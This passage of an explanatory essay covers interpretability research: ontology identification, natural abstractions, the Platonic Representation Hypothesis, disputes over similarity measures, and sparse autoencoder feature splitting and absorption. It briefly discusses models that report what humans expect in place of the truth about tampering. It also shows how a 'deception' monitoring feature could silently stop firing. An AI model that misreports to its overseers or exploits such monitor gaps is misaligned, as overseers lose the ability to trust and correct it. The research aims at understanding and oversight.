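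Christiano and colleagues could not say whether ontology identification, the problem this mismatch creates, made up 50% or 5% of what remained to be solved. Christiano thought there was perhaps a 50% chance that a solution exists that works even in the worst case, and the group hoped for significant progress by the end of 2022. In 2026 Friedl and colleagues were still trying to state the problem precisely and offered no solution.

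Christiano and colleagues also describe what they would do if they had to use a powerful AI without a solution. They would train many reporters with different penalties and data, and treat a plan as dangerous if even one reported tampering. A reporter that fails will most likely give the answer people would give, so one report of tampering should count for more than a majority of reassuring answers. This reasoning does not hold if training has rewarded any of the reporters for raising alarms or disagreeing with the others.

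## The dispute over whether stronger models converge on the same representations

The SmartVault thought experiment assumes that a capable AI could predict what happens in a room without representing anything that matches "diamond". Some researchers think this is unlikely because the structure of the world favours certain concepts, so any system that predicts the world well will end up with roughly the same ones. If so, a weaker model's dictionary would contain much of what a stronger model represents, and people would have words for much of it.

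Those are two separate predictions, one for each gap. Most of the experiments compare models with one another, so they provide evidence about the gap between models but little about human concepts.

### Why different minds might learn the same concepts

John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, starts with examples from physics. A box of gas contains a vast number of molecules, and their collisions soon scramble any detail about where each one is. Predicting how the gas will affect something across the room requires only its energy, volume and number of molecules. A gear also contains countless atoms, but only its angle affects the rest of the gearbox.

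Wentworth's natural abstraction hypothesis generalises from such cases. It makes three claims:

1. For most physical systems, a short summary contains everything that matters far away from the system.
2. Many different kinds of mind learn roughly the same summaries.
3. These summaries are the concepts that people use in everyday thought.

The second claim could hold without the third, in which case AI systems would resemble one another but not us.

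*Natural Latents* (2025) proves theorems about part of this dispute. A latent variable is something an agent does not observe directly but uses to explain what it does observe. Suppose someone flips a bent coin ten thousand times and splits the results into two halves. The coin's bias is a latent variable. Once you know the bias, the first half doesn't help you predict the second, and you can estimate the bias well from either half alone. A latent variable with both properties is "natural", and these conditions are necessary and sufficient to guarantee that one agent's variable translates into another's. The guarantee also means that if an old theory predicted two parts of the world correctly, its natural latents for those parts will still have counterparts in the theory that replaces it.

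The theorems don't show which human concepts are natural in this sense. *Natural Latents* notes that two agents would still have to work out which words refer to natural latents, and which parts of the world those latents are defined over.

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) proposes that neural networks trained on images and those trained on text are converging on the same statistical model of the world. The name refers to Plato's cave, where prisoners see only shadows of real objects. In this analogy, images and texts are the shadows, and the world is what casts them.

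Huh and colleagues give three reasons to expect stronger models to converge. Each task a representation must serve adds constraints, so fewer representations work for many tasks than for a few. If there is a best representation, a larger network is more likely to be able to express it. Networks also tend towards simple solutions, which should keep large ones from filling their spare capacity with idiosyncratic structure.

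They also prove convergence in an idealised world made of separate events. A network sees pairs of observations and learns to tell those that occurred close together in time from those paired at random. With enough data, its similarity score for observations a and b becomes

similarity(a, b) = log [P(a | b) / P(a)] + constant.

For example, if b's presence makes a four times as likely, the score is log 4 plus the constant. If each event has exactly one image and one caption, the probabilities are the same for images as for captions, so a network trained on either will learn the same similarities.

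Real images and captions don't match one to one. A reviewer gave Huh and colleagues the example of "I believe in the freedom of speech", which is hard to photograph. Huh and colleagues accept that two models with access to different information cannot fully converge. They also limit their argument to systems that do many tasks, since a system built for one purpose may do best with shortcuts that have little to do with reality.

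### A mind that models only quantum fields

In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky*, Wentworth traces most of his disagreement with Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the most pessimistic writers on AI risk, to this question. As Wentworth describes it, Yudkowsky's view is that AI systems will use concepts fundamentally alien to ours, at least where it matters. In the extreme version, a human concept translated into the AI's terms would be too long to fit inside the AI. Wentworth thinks there is perhaps a 10 to 20% chance that Yudkowsky is basically right.

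In the comments, Wentworth illustrates the view with an AI that models the whole world as quantum fields. Its model contains people in the sense that it simulates the fields they are made of, but its reasoning never uses the concept of a person. It could still hold a conversation by simulating what would happen after each sound its loudspeaker could make and choosing the sound that leads to its goal. To give it an instruction about people, someone would have to specify "people" in terms of fields.

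Another commenter, Ozzie Gooen, objected that such an AI could work out how people use their words and act on that. Wentworth replied that nothing would push it to do so. To pass an exam, for instance, it could act like the human simulator in the SmartVault example and predict which answers the grader will mark correct, without reasoning about what the questions mean.

The example shows that a system could be capable without human concepts, but it doesn't make such a system likely. It would need more computation than anyone could supply, and Wentworth doesn't expect a real AI to work this way. An AI with limited computation needs summaries, so the argument from the gas and the gear applies again. David Jilk, who also commented, pointed out that an AI that shared none of our concepts could learn nothing from our books and would have to redo centuries of science by experiment.

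In the comments, Yudkowsky gives a milder view than the one Wentworth describes. He would not be surprised to find distinct thoughts about electrons inside an AI. He expects more mismatch for concepts about what one can do with things, and still more for concepts that depend on the mind that holds them. "Easy to understand" is an example of the last kind, because what counts as easy depends on who is trying to understand. On this view, models could agree about most of physics and still have no counterpart for much of what people value.

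### Two ways to score likeness

To compare two networks, researchers feed both the same inputs and check whether inputs that are close together in one network's activations are also close together in the other's. They can't compare the activations number by number, because positions in one network's activations have no fixed relation to positions in the other's.

One family of measures looks at nearest neighbours. For each input, researchers list the k inputs with the most similar activations in each network, and count how many appear on both lists. The score is the average share in common, from 0 to 1. The other family looks at the overall geometry. Its usual measure is centred kernel alignment, or CKA. Researchers make a table of the similarities between every pair of inputs in each network, adjust both tables so that their averages are zero, and compute

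CKA = ⟨K, L⟩ / (‖K‖ ‖L‖),

where K and L are the two tables and ⟨K, L⟩ is the sum of the products of matching entries. The result is 1 if the tables are proportional to each other.

As a toy example, suppose each activation is a single number, so that each model places eight things along a line.

| Input | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Wolf | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Cat | 3 | 20 | 1 |
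| Lion | 4 | 21 | 4 |
| Car | 20 | 3 | 20 |
| Bus | 21 | 4 | 23 |
| Canoe | 23 | 23 | 21 |
| Ferry | 24 | 24 | 24 |

Model A separates animals from vehicles and pairs dog with wolf and cat with lion. Model B keeps all of A's pairs but scatters them, so cat is near canoe. Model C keeps animals and vehicles apart but pairs dog with cat, as pets, and wolf with lion, as wild animals. When each activation is a single number, CKA is the squared correlation between two columns.

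| Compared with model A | Neighbour overlap, k = 1 | Neighbour overlap, k = 3 | CKA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model B | 1 | 0.33 | 0.09 |
| Model C | 0 | 1 | 0.98 |

By neighbour overlap with k = 1, B is identical to A, and C has nothing in common with A. CKA and neighbour overlap with k = 3 both give nearly the opposite result. Much of the dispute over the Platonic Representation Hypothesis comes from choices of measure and settings like these.

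Huh and colleagues relied mainly on neighbour overlap with k = 10. Among 78 vision models, those that did well on a wide range of tasks had more similar representations than those that did badly. To compare vision and language models, they gave 1,024 Wikipedia images to vision models and the images' captions to language models, then compared the neighbours. The better a language model was at predicting text, the more its neighbours matched those of the vision models. But the overlap reached only 0.16, against about 0.01 by chance. Huh and colleagues left open whether the remaining mismatch was noise or a real difference.

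### Does the trend survive calibration?

Larger models can get higher similarity scores for reasons unrelated to what they represent. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) identified two in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*. The first is width, the number of entries in each activation. With thousands of entries and only 1,024 inputs, even random activations have a CKA well above zero, and this chance level rises with width. Neighbour overlap hardly has this problem, because its chance level depends only on k and the number of inputs. The second is depth, because researchers usually compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the best match, which gives deeper models more opportunities to score high by chance.

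To correct for both, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the captions so that they no longer belonged to their images, and recomputed the best match many times. This gives a threshold τ that unrelated data would rarely exceed. The calibrated score is

(s − τ) / (1 − τ),

where s is the original score, or zero if s is below τ. A perfect match still scores 1.

Gröger and colleagues applied the calibration to 204 pairs of a vision model and a language model. The correlation between CKA and the language model's capability fell from 0.86 to 0.45, while the correlation for neighbour overlap stayed near 0.85. They concluded that models converge on which inputs are neighbours but not on the overall geometry, and called this the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis.

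Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, replied that the correction itself can remove the trend. The CKA score expected by chance differs from layer to layer, and the threshold for a best match tends to reflect the layer where that chance score is highest, which may not be the layer where the real match occurs. In an invented example, a small model's best match is 0.50 with a threshold of 0.20, and a large model's is 0.60 with a threshold of 0.45. The calibrated scores are 0.38 and 0.27, so the large model looks less aligned despite its higher raw score.

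Shi and colleagues measured the trend as a rank correlation between model size and CKA, where 1 means CKA always rises with size and −1 means it always falls.

| Language model family | CKA trend before calibration | CKA trend after calibration |
|---|---|---|
| BLOOMZ | 0.89 | −0.02 |
| LLaMA-1 | 0.68 | −0.85 |
| OpenLLaMA | 0.88 | 0.18 |
| Pythia | 0.93 | 0.89 |

When the researchers fixed the layer in advance, at the middle or the end of the network, the calibrated trend kept its original direction in all four families. The loss of the trend is therefore weak evidence against convergence in overall geometry. But these results aren't evidence for convergence either, because LLaMA-1 and OpenLLaMA had only three sizes each, too few for a trend to be statistically significant, and the results depended on how the researchers prepared the activations. For BLOOMZ at the middle layer, leaving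 out a step that clips extreme values changed the trend in CKA from 0.70 to −1.00, and the trend in neighbour overlap, the measure that had survived calibration, from 0.84 to −0.92.

*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) also questioned the contrast between local and global structure. For each model, it linked all the inputs into one network with the smallest possible total link length, then compared which links two models shared. More capable models shared more links, but the lengths of the links matched much less closely. The paper interpreted this as convergence in global structure. However, Shi and colleagues found that about 88% of the shared links join an input to its nearest neighbour, so the new measure mostly repeats the old one.

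### Coarse agreement and fine detail

A set of 1,024 images is sparse. If it contains only two pictures of cars, each will be the other's nearest neighbour in both models, however differently the models represent cars. *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) repeated the comparison with up to 15 million images and captions, and overlap at k = 10 fell from 0.135 to 0.008. In a larger set, a car's nearest neighbour might be a car in the same pose in a vision model, but a caption about the same make of car in a language model.

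When k instead grew in proportion to the set, at 1% of its size, the overlap stayed stable. Models A and C in the toy example show the same pattern, since both have the other three animals as a dog's neighbours but differ in which is closest. Shi and colleagues point out that with a fixed k, the neighbours being compared lie closer together as the set grows, so at least part of the fall in overlap reflects a change of scale. This is compatible with Koepke and colleagues' conclusion that vision and language models share broad categories but organise the detail differently.

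They also tested whether newer language models continue the upward trend. The newer models' match with the vision model levelled off on benchmarks of reasoning and general knowledge, but the trend partly continued on two older tests of language prediction.

Fine detail matters for an interpretability vocabulary because dictionary entries are often narrow. But comparing vision models with language models is a hard test, and people who reuse a vocabulary would normally carry it from one language model to another, where the evidence for convergence is better. Pairs of models trained on the same kind of data kept an overlap between 0.35 and 0.62 even on the larger sets. When six language models from different families processed captions of images from the same category, their orderings of the distances between captions correlated at 0.94 to 0.98.

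### Language models that agree before they answer

High scores between language models need a baseline too. In *Convergence Without Understanding*, Usama and Chang (2026) compared 14 language models of 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, plus two of 70 and 72 billion to check the effect of scale. The models answered 800 questions on mathematics, science, common sense and popular misconceptions. The average CKA was 0.612 between trained models and 0.864 between untrained models with random parameters.

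Untrained networks have learned nothing, so any similarity between them comes from their similar design. CKA can therefore be high even when two networks share no knowledge. The scores were not calibrated in the way Gröger and colleagues recommend, but width is unlikely to explain the whole result, because neighbour overlap was also higher for untrained models (0.592) than for trained ones (0.435). Usama and Chang conclude that training moves models away from a common starting point, though the models could still learn many of the same concepts during training.

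The similarity was also concentrated in the earlier layers. Usama and Chang split each model at the first layer where a simple classifier could predict, better than chance, whether the model's answer would be right. The average CKA was 0.875 before that point and 0.274 after it. They infer that models encode a question in similar ways and then reason about it differently, so interpretability findings about early layers should carry over to other models while findings about late layers mostly won't. Part of the drop may occur simply because the last layers prepare the next token and these models divide text into different sets of tokens.

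Usama and Chang then tested whether the shared information affects the models' answers. A classifier trained on one model's activations correctly predicted whether a second model would answer correctly 66% of the time, slightly better than the 62.9% achieved by always guessing the more common outcome. Removing the relevant directions from the activations changed only 1.5% of answers, or 5.5% on a larger set of questions. So two models may make little use of the information they share.

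*The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) raises the more basic objection that similarity scores measure whether two representations vary together, not what either is about. Philosophers call this the disjunction problem. If an animal's brain responds in the same way to flies and to small black pellets, its response could represent "fly" or "fly or pellet", and we can't tell which from any record of when it responds. Two models could likewise have matching neighbours on every test input while one tracks whether the diamond is safe and the other whether it looks safe.

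### Do models converge on human concepts?

Some evidence suggests that stronger models do converge on the same representations. Huh and colleagues reproduced a finding that language models, which learn about colours only from text, arrange colours much as people perceive them. Statistics about which colours occur together in images gave roughly the same arrangement. Colour is a favourable case, though, because people often write about the colours they see.

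*Teaching AI to see the world more like we do* (Lampinen and Greff, 2025) describes a Google DeepMind comparison in which people and vision models saw three images at a time and picked the odd one out. Given a tapir, a sheep and a birthday cake, both chose the cake. Given a fox, a starfish and a cat, most people chose the starfish, while most of the models chose the cat, apparently because of background colour and texture. Google DeepMind found such mismatches across many kinds of vision model, including some trained with labels and some trained without them.

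In the fox example, most models' judgements match one another but differ from people's. A researcher who compared only the models would find convergence but miss the difference from human judgement.

The mismatch was also fairly easy to reduce. The team kept a vision model's parameters fixed and trained a small extra component on a public collection of human odd-one-out judgements. They used the resulting model to simulate human choices on a million new images, then retrained other models on these simulated choices. The retrained models agreed with people much more often, and they got better at learning a category from a single example and at handling unfamiliar kinds of image.

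Since a small component on top of a fixed model was enough, the model probably already represented most of what it needed to group a fox with a cat but gave too much weight to other properties. That is a milder problem than having no counterpart for a human concept. People could also supply the right answer because the categories were familiar, whereas nobody can collect human judgements about a concept that people don't have.

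Where current models do resemble people, the cause may be that they learn from photographs people chose to take and text people chose to write, rather than the structure of the world. Huh and colleagues acknowledge that researchers also tend to design systems that imitate human reasoning, which could produce human-like representations even if other kinds of intelligence are possible. A system that learned mainly from its own experiments, or from instruments that record things people never perceive, would be a better test of the natural abstraction hypothesis.

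### Concepts that shared inputs don't reach

Even if the convergence hypotheses are true, a stronger model can have concepts that a weaker one lacks. The argument from many tasks is that succeeding at them constrains a model's representations, so it gives no reason to expect a model that fails some of the tasks to have the concepts they require. Two future models might have nearly identical representations that differ from those of every model today. A concept can also be natural before anyone has it, as zero was for cultures that counted without it.

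*Will AGI Learn Alien Concepts?* argues that convergence is more likely for some kinds of concept than for others. For everyday objects such as dogs and chairs, a more advanced system may have no better option than the features people already use. New concepts are more likely in physics and mathematics, where people themselves keep replacing old concepts with more useful ones. The essay also predicts new concepts in specialised activities, because the concept of a "pawn" depends on the game of chess, and an AI could invent many activities of its own.

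The similarity tests mostly use the first kind of material, such as captioned photographs. A concept that a stronger model uses only for advanced mathematics would stay inactive on nearly all of it. Suppose two models are identical except that the stronger one has an extra feature, which is active on one of the 1,024 Wikipedia captions and changes all ten of that caption's nearest neighbours. The caption also drops out of about ten other captions' neighbour lists, changing one of the ten entries in each. The average overlap between the two models' neighbour lists falls from 1 to about 0.998.

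Harder questions can reveal differences between models' concepts only if the similarity measure can detect them. Usama and Chang found that models' representations were more alike on questions that most of the models got wrong (a CKA of 0.897) than on questions that most got right (0.830), except in mathematics, where the order reversed. They suggest that attention spreads more evenly over a hard question, which makes different models process it in similar ways. But when every model fails a question, none of them is using the concept needed to solve it.

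On questions that one model solved and the other failed, the average CKA in the middle layers was 0.935, higher than the 0.897 on questions both models solved. Whatever led the models to different answers barely affected the score. The cause might have been a missing concept, an error in the later layers or a difference in what each model remembered. To distinguish these, researchers would have to examine individual features on these questions, because an average over all the activations hides them.

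## Feature splitting: what larger dictionaries find in the same model

A dictionary can show the individual features that a similarity score averages away. But researchers must choose its number of entries before training, and the choice affects what they find. In a larger dictionary trained on the same model, several narrow entries often replace one broad entry. Researchers call this feature splitting. Larger dictionaries also have entries for concepts that smaller ones missed altogether.

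Experiments on feature splitting enlarge the dictionary but keep the model the same, so if a larger dictionary reveals a new concept, the model already had it. Concepts missing from the old dictionary also turn up when a model gets stronger, but in that case the model itself has changed.

### From one entry to eleven

Splitting got its name from an early experiment on a one-layer language model. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) trained dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 entries on this model's activations. For example, the dictionary with 512 entries had one entry for base64, a code that writes any kind of data, such as an email attachment, mostly as letters and digits. The dictionary with 4,096 entries had three for base64, and the one with 16,384 had many more.

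Two of the three entries were easy to label because one was active mainly on letters and the other on digits. The third seemed to follow no rule until the researchers noticed that it responded strongly to "ICAgICAg", which decodes to six spaces. It was active on base64 that encodes ordinary text. Nobody had been looking for this distinction, but people could understand it once they saw it. The smallest dictionary lacked the concept, but finding it did not require a stronger model.

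The narrower entries also differ in what they lead the model to predict. The smallest dictionary has one entry for the word "the" in mathematical writing. In a larger dictionary, an entry for "the" in machine learning texts raises the odds that "dataset" or "classifier" comes next, while an entry for "the" in abstract algebra raises the odds of "quotient" and "subgroup". Bricken and colleagues conjectured that a dictionary of unlimited size would return an ideal set of features, and that smaller dictionaries give a coarser summary of that set.

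Eight months later, Anthropic applied the method to Claude 3 Sonnet, then its medium-sized commercial model. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained three dictionaries on the model's middle layer, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million entries. The smallest had one entry for San Francisco, the next had two and the largest had eleven. The larger dictionaries also had a group of earthquake entries with directions close to the San Francisco ones, while the smallest had no earthquake entries in that area.

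The smallest dictionary might label a text about Alcatraz "San Francisco", which is vague but true, because only larger dictionaries split that feature into more specific ones. But if the smallest dictionary omits earthquakes, a text about one might get no label that mentions them.

### Concepts the model knows and the dictionary lacks

Claude 3 Sonnet could list all the London boroughs and name dozens of streets in many of them. Yet in their largest dictionary, Templeton and colleagues found entries for only about 60% of the boroughs. To look for a concept, they gave the model a phrase such as "The physicist Richard Feynman" and took the five entries most active on the last token. Sonnet wrote a label for each entry, and a person judged whether any label was specifically about the concept. An entry with a poor label would fail this check, so a few of the missing boroughs may have had entries.

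Whether a concept had an entry depended mainly on how often it appeared in text. Templeton and colleagues tested 100 to 200 concepts in each of four categories: chemical elements, cities, animals, and fruits and vegetables. Common elements almost always had an entry and rare ones did not. The cut-off was about the same in every category, and it followed a simple rule. A dictionary has an even chance of including a concept with frequency

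f ≈ 1/N,

where N is the number of live entries, meaning those that were active at least once in a sample of 10 million tokens. Many entries in the larger dictionaries were dead, including about 65% of those in the largest.

| Dictionary | Live entries | Concept with an even chance of an entry |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 1.0 million | 1 token in 1 million |
| 4 million | 2.7 million | 1 token in 2.7 million |
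| 34 million | 12 million | 1 token in 12 million |

By this rule, a dictionary would need about a billion live entries to capture a concept that appears once in a billion tokens, about 83 times as many as the largest dictionary had. Training compute is proportional to the number of entries times the amount of text. If the autoencoder needs a fixed number of examples of each concept, the text must also grow 83-fold, and training would take about 7,000 times as much compute.

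The true figure could be lower. In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) trained dictionaries on OpenAI's GPT-4 and found that the amount of training text needed grew only as the 0.65 power of the number of entries. That would make the factor about 1,500, but they expect the trend to break down at some size. Either way, the estimate extrapolates from one model to dictionaries far larger than any tested on it.

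A concept without its own entry may still be represented by a combination of other entries. Templeton and colleagues give the example of "large non-capital city" and "in New York state", which together pick out New York City. A reader could work that out from the labels because both are familiar and the reader already knows a city that fits. Identifying a concept the reader had never encountered would be much harder.

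Sonnet and its dictionaries were trained on similar text, so Templeton and colleagues could not tell whether the model's training data or the dictionary's affected which concepts got entries. If it is mainly the dictionary's, researchers who know what to look for can get an entry for a rare concept by adding text about it, as they did with the biases of reward models. The concepts that set a stronger model apart may well be specialised, such as those it uses in research mathematics, which come up rarely in ordinary text. They would then be among the last to get entries, even in a dictionary trained on the stronger model itself.

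### New concepts or new combinations?

Some of the extra entries in a larger dictionary repeat old information in a new form, so counting them doesn't tell us how many concepts the smaller dictionary lacked. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) tested which entries were new. They trained dictionaries of several sizes on the small model GPT-2, then added entries from a 1,536-entry dictionary to a 768-entry one, one at a time. An added entry contained something new if it helped the smaller dictionary rebuild activations more accurately, but if accuracy fell, the smaller dictionary had already covered that information and was now counting it twice.

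The result depended largely on how close the added entry's direction was to the nearest one in the smaller dictionary. The usual measure is cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles. Entries that scored below 0.7 tended to help, and 657 of the 1,536 did. One activated on the phrase "make sure", and its nearest neighbours in the smaller dictionary scored only about 0.3. On text that activated this entry, the smaller dictionary's average error rose from 2.70 to 3.29, roughly twice the rise in the larger one. So the smaller dictionary's error came partly from missing features, not only from blurred ones.

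The other entries overlapped with entries in the smaller dictionary, and some were close to several of them. Leask and colleagues explain this with the example of a model that processes pictures of three shapes in three colours. A small dictionary might have six entries: red, green, blue, circle, square and triangle. A larger one might have nine, one for each combination, such as "blue square". The larger dictionary contains no new information, but it needs only one active entry per picture instead of two. Training penalises active entries, so it favours the nine combinations.

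To look for such combinations in practice, Leask and colleagues trained a second sparse autoencoder on the directions in a dictionary of 49,152 entries. It rebuilt each direction from a few of 2,304 more basic ones. For example, it rebuilt the entry for Albert Einstein from basic directions for scientists, famous people, Germany, astronomy, electricity and words that start with a capital E. Given the labels of an entry's basic directions, GPT-4o-mini picked the correct entry out of five 73% of the time, against 20% by chance. The basic directions also resembled entries in ordinary dictionaries of a similar size.

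Leask and colleagues concluded that sparse autoencoders do not find canonical units, meaning a unique and complete set of features that cannot be broken down further. Small dictionaries are incomplete, and large ones still contain features that can be broken down further. They advised trying several sizes and using whichever suits the task.

The evidence that entries can be split into smaller pieces is weaker than the evidence that small dictionaries are incomplete. The pieces accounted for only 55% of the variance in the directions, so "Einstein" may include much that is specific to Einstein. The experiments also covered only two small models and no dictionary near the size of Anthropic's. Still, they are a reason for caution about any long list of "new" entries. If a stronger model's dictionary had an entry for "blue square" and a weaker model's did not, the weaker model might still represent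 blue squares well.

### Entries with holes in them

The penalty on active entries can also damage an entry that people already rely on. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) studied Gemma 2 2B on naming the first letter of a word, a task with a known right answer. One dictionary had an entry that looked like a detector for words starting with S. It was active on nearly every such word tested, but not on "short", even though the model could correctly name that word's first letter.

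A separate entry for the word "short" had activated in place of the "starts with S" entry. Chanin and colleagues call this feature absorption, and a small calculation shows why training favours it. Suppose "starts with S" and "short" have perpendicular directions s and t, each of length 1. The word "snake" produces the activation s, and the word "short" produces s + t. One possible dictionary has entries with directions s and t, and another has entries with directions s and (s + t)/√2.

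| Dictionary | Active on "snake" | Active on "short" | Penalty on "short" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate directions | "starts with S" at 1 | "starts with S" at 1, "short" at 1 | 2λ |
| Blended direction | "starts with S" at 1 | "short" at 1.41 | 1.41λ |

Both dictionaries rebuild both words exactly. The blended one has the lower penalty, so training favors it, and the "starts with S" entry is no longer active on "short". This can happen whenever one feature always occurs with another, as "short" always occurs with "starts with S". In simulations with four artificial features, the autoencoder recovered all four when they occurred independently, but when one feature occurred only alongside a second, the autoencoder absorbed the second.

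Chanin and colleagues checked that the same thing happened in Gemma. Switching off the "short" entry weakened the model's preference for the letter S far more than switching off any other entry. After they removed the "starts with S" component from that entry's direction, switching the entry off had no significant effect. They found absorption in every dictionary they tested, including hundreds that other researchers had released. It was more common in larger dictionaries and in those with fewer active entries.

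A larger dictionary can therefore open gaps in a vocabulary as well as fill some, and a gap like this one is easy to miss. The label "starts with S" fits every strong example, so it would do well in the usual tests. The same could happen to an entry labelled "deception" that a company uses to monitor its models. If a larger dictionary had a separate entry for one kind of deception, the general entry might stop responding to that kind, and an alarm attached to it would not go off.

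### What no dictionary has rebuilt

Larger dictionaries alone may not capture everything in a model's activations. If they could, the error in rebuilding activations should shrink towards zero as dictionaries grow. Gao and colleagues trained a dictionary of 16 million entries on GPT-4, a scale close to Anthropic's. When they replaced the activations at one layer with the dictionary's version, GPT-4 predicted text only about as well as a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's training compute.

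The same dictionary scores 98.2% on an older measure, which compares the damage from using the dictionary with the damage from setting every activation at that layer to zero. Zeroing a layer does so much damage that even a poor dictionary scores well by comparison.

Gao and colleagues also fitted a curve to the error for dictionaries of different sizes:

error = a·nᵇ + e,

where n is the number of entries and b is negative. The first term shrinks as the dictionary grows, but e does not. With the values they report for GPT-4, e is about 0.20 of the variance when 32 entries are active at a time, and about 0.18 when 128 are. If the curve holds, even an unlimited dictionary with 32 active entries could explain only about 80% of the variance. Gao and colleagues suggested that the activations might contain noise or some other kind of structure that sparse directions do not capture.

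The leftover error is not simply noise. Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, studied dictionaries for Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 models of 2 to 9 billion parameters. They looked for a single matrix B that could predict the error from the activation x:

x − x̂ ≈ Bx.

The matrix predicted between 15% and 72% of the variance in the error, depending on the dictionary. This predictable part shrank as dictionaries grew, which fits the idea that it contains features the dictionary has yet to learn. But in the middle layers of the Gemma models, the unpredictable part stayed at roughly the same share of the total variance across a wide range of dictionary sizes with the same number of active entries. Larger dictionaries also did badly on mostly the same tokens as smaller ones.

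When Engels and colleagues trained a new autoencoder on the unpredictable part alone, it reconstructed that part poorly and its entries were harder to interpret. But removing this part worsened the model's predictions about as much as its size would suggest, so the model does use it. Some of this part comes from the method, because adding information from dictionaries for earlier parts of the network reduced it.

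These experiments don't show that the remainder is the messy structure that Christiano and colleagues worry about, and they used models far weaker than today's best. But training larger dictionaries of the same kind seems unlikely to remove the remainder.

### The case for stable features

By 2025 the evidence suggested that a dictionary's entries depend heavily on its size, and other work had found that they also change with the random seed used in training. Peng and colleagues argued in 2026 that a stable set of features, which they call atomic, underlies these varying entries. According to their main theorem, the recovery principle, a dictionary too small to hold all the atomic features learns the most common ones, and a larger dictionary keeps these and adds rarer ones.

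Their analogy is a person who looks out every morning at a tree beside a sidewalk. With very few words available, the person might invent "sidewalktree". But they would then need two words, "sidewalktree" and "nosidewalk", to describe a tree in a field. The words "tree" and "sidewalk" describe every case at least as briefly, so even someone with a small vocabulary has a reason to adopt them.

More exactly, the theorem guarantees that a dictionary with m entries recovers a feature if

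p ≥ C·T(m),

where p is the share of inputs on which the feature is active, T(m) is the sum of those shares for all features outside the m most common, and C is a constant. Suppose the second most common feature is a quarter as common as the first, the third a ninth as common, and so on. The guarantee then covers on the order of √m features. Leaving the constant aside, that is about 100 in a dictionary of 10,000 entries and 1,000 in a dictionary of a million. This is a small fraction, though dictionaries recovered far more in simulations.

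The theorem rests on several assumptions:

1. Each activation is exactly a sum of a few directions, and these directions are distinct enough to tell apart.
2. The dictionary may use as many active entries at a time as the model has active features.
3. Any two features sometimes occur apart, and their strengths vary freely.
4. Training gets reasonably close to the best dictionary of its size.

The third assumption accounts for much of the disagreement with Leask and colleagues. In their example, each colour and shape is either present or absent, so a single entry for "blue square" is enough. If a picture could be faintly blue but clearly square, that entry would match only one ratio of blueness to squareness, and the dictionary would need separate entries for "blue" and "square" again. Features probably differ in how close they are to all-or-nothing. The assumption also rules out pairs such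 as "short" and "starts with S", so Peng and colleagues proved a separate theorem for families with one parent feature and two children.

The first assumption is harder to defend because Engels and colleagues found a sizeable remainder that did not look like a sum of sparse directions. Nobody knows how many features a real model uses at once, so we can't be sure the second assumption holds.

Peng and colleagues tested the theory on two embedding models, gemini-embedding-2 and llama-embed-nemotron-8b, which turn a whole text into one list of numbers for uses such as search. For each model, they trained nine dictionaries, doubling in size from 512 entries to 131,072. About 70% of the entries in the 4,096-entry dictionaries had a match (cosine similarity of at least 0.7) in all five larger dictionaries. More common features were more likely to persist.

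This does not contradict the 657 new entries that Leask and colleagues found when they measured how much of a larger dictionary was missing from a smaller one. Peng and colleagues measured how much of a smaller dictionary survived in larger ones, and a dictionary can keep most of its old entries while doubling in size.

The training text made more difference. Peng and colleagues trained dictionaries of 16,384 entries on different collections of text, such as datasets based on Wikipedia and datasets without it. Pairs of dictionaries shared between 26% and 59% of their directions, so 41% to 74% of the entries had no match when only the text changed. For principal component analysis, an older way of finding directions in data, the shared portion never passed 15%.

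The most surprising prediction was that a broad feature lost to splitting would reappear in a large enough dictionary, and the feature for words that begin with "a" did. The table shows, for each beginning, the share of words that activated the general "a" entry in the Gemini model.

| Dictionary size | "ah" | "ab" | "ap" | "as" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 100% | 96% | 88% | 99% |
| 2,048 | 100% | 24% | 34% | 39% |
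| 131,072 | 100% | 95% | 93% | 98% |

In the dictionary with 2,048 entries, separate entries for "ab", "ap" and "as" had absorbed most of the general entry. The dictionary with 131,072 entries still had those narrow entries, but its general entry was active on nearly all the words again. Peng and colleagues explain this by the number of entries available for a general concept (the parent) and its narrower versions (the children). With one entry, the dictionary learns a blend of the parent and its children, with a few, each child gets an entry that has the parent mixed in, and with enough, the parent and each child get their own entries.

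Peng and colleagues suggest that splitting may come mainly from allowing too few active entries, rather than from dictionary size. The largest dictionaries could have 128 active entries at a time and the smallest only 32, and the dip disappeared when the small ones were given 128 as well. Their theory implies that Anthropic's dictionaries for Claude 3 Sonnet also allowed too few. If so, some of the eleven San Francisco entries were a product of the training settings, and a better-tuned dictionary would have kept one entry for the city alongside those for its landmarks. Nobody outside Anthropic can easily check this, since the model is private.

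The "a" example also shows that the 70% figure overstates stability. The general entry in the 2,048-entry dictionary still pointed almost entirely in the "a" direction, so it would count as a match, although it was inactive on most words beginning with "ab". When Peng and colleagues matched entries by when they were active instead of by direction, persistence was 60% for the Gemini model and 66% for the Nemotron one. These figures are still high enough to weaken the claim that splitting leaves nothing stable. But Peng and colleagues say the next thing to test is the activations inside ordinary language models, where earlier researchers had observed splitting.

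### Changing the model instead of the dictionary

These results concern how well a dictionary covers one fixed model, so they do not show that a stronger model has concepts a weaker one lacks. To test that, researchers have to compare models, for example by applying one model's dictionary to another or by tracking a neuron as a network grows.

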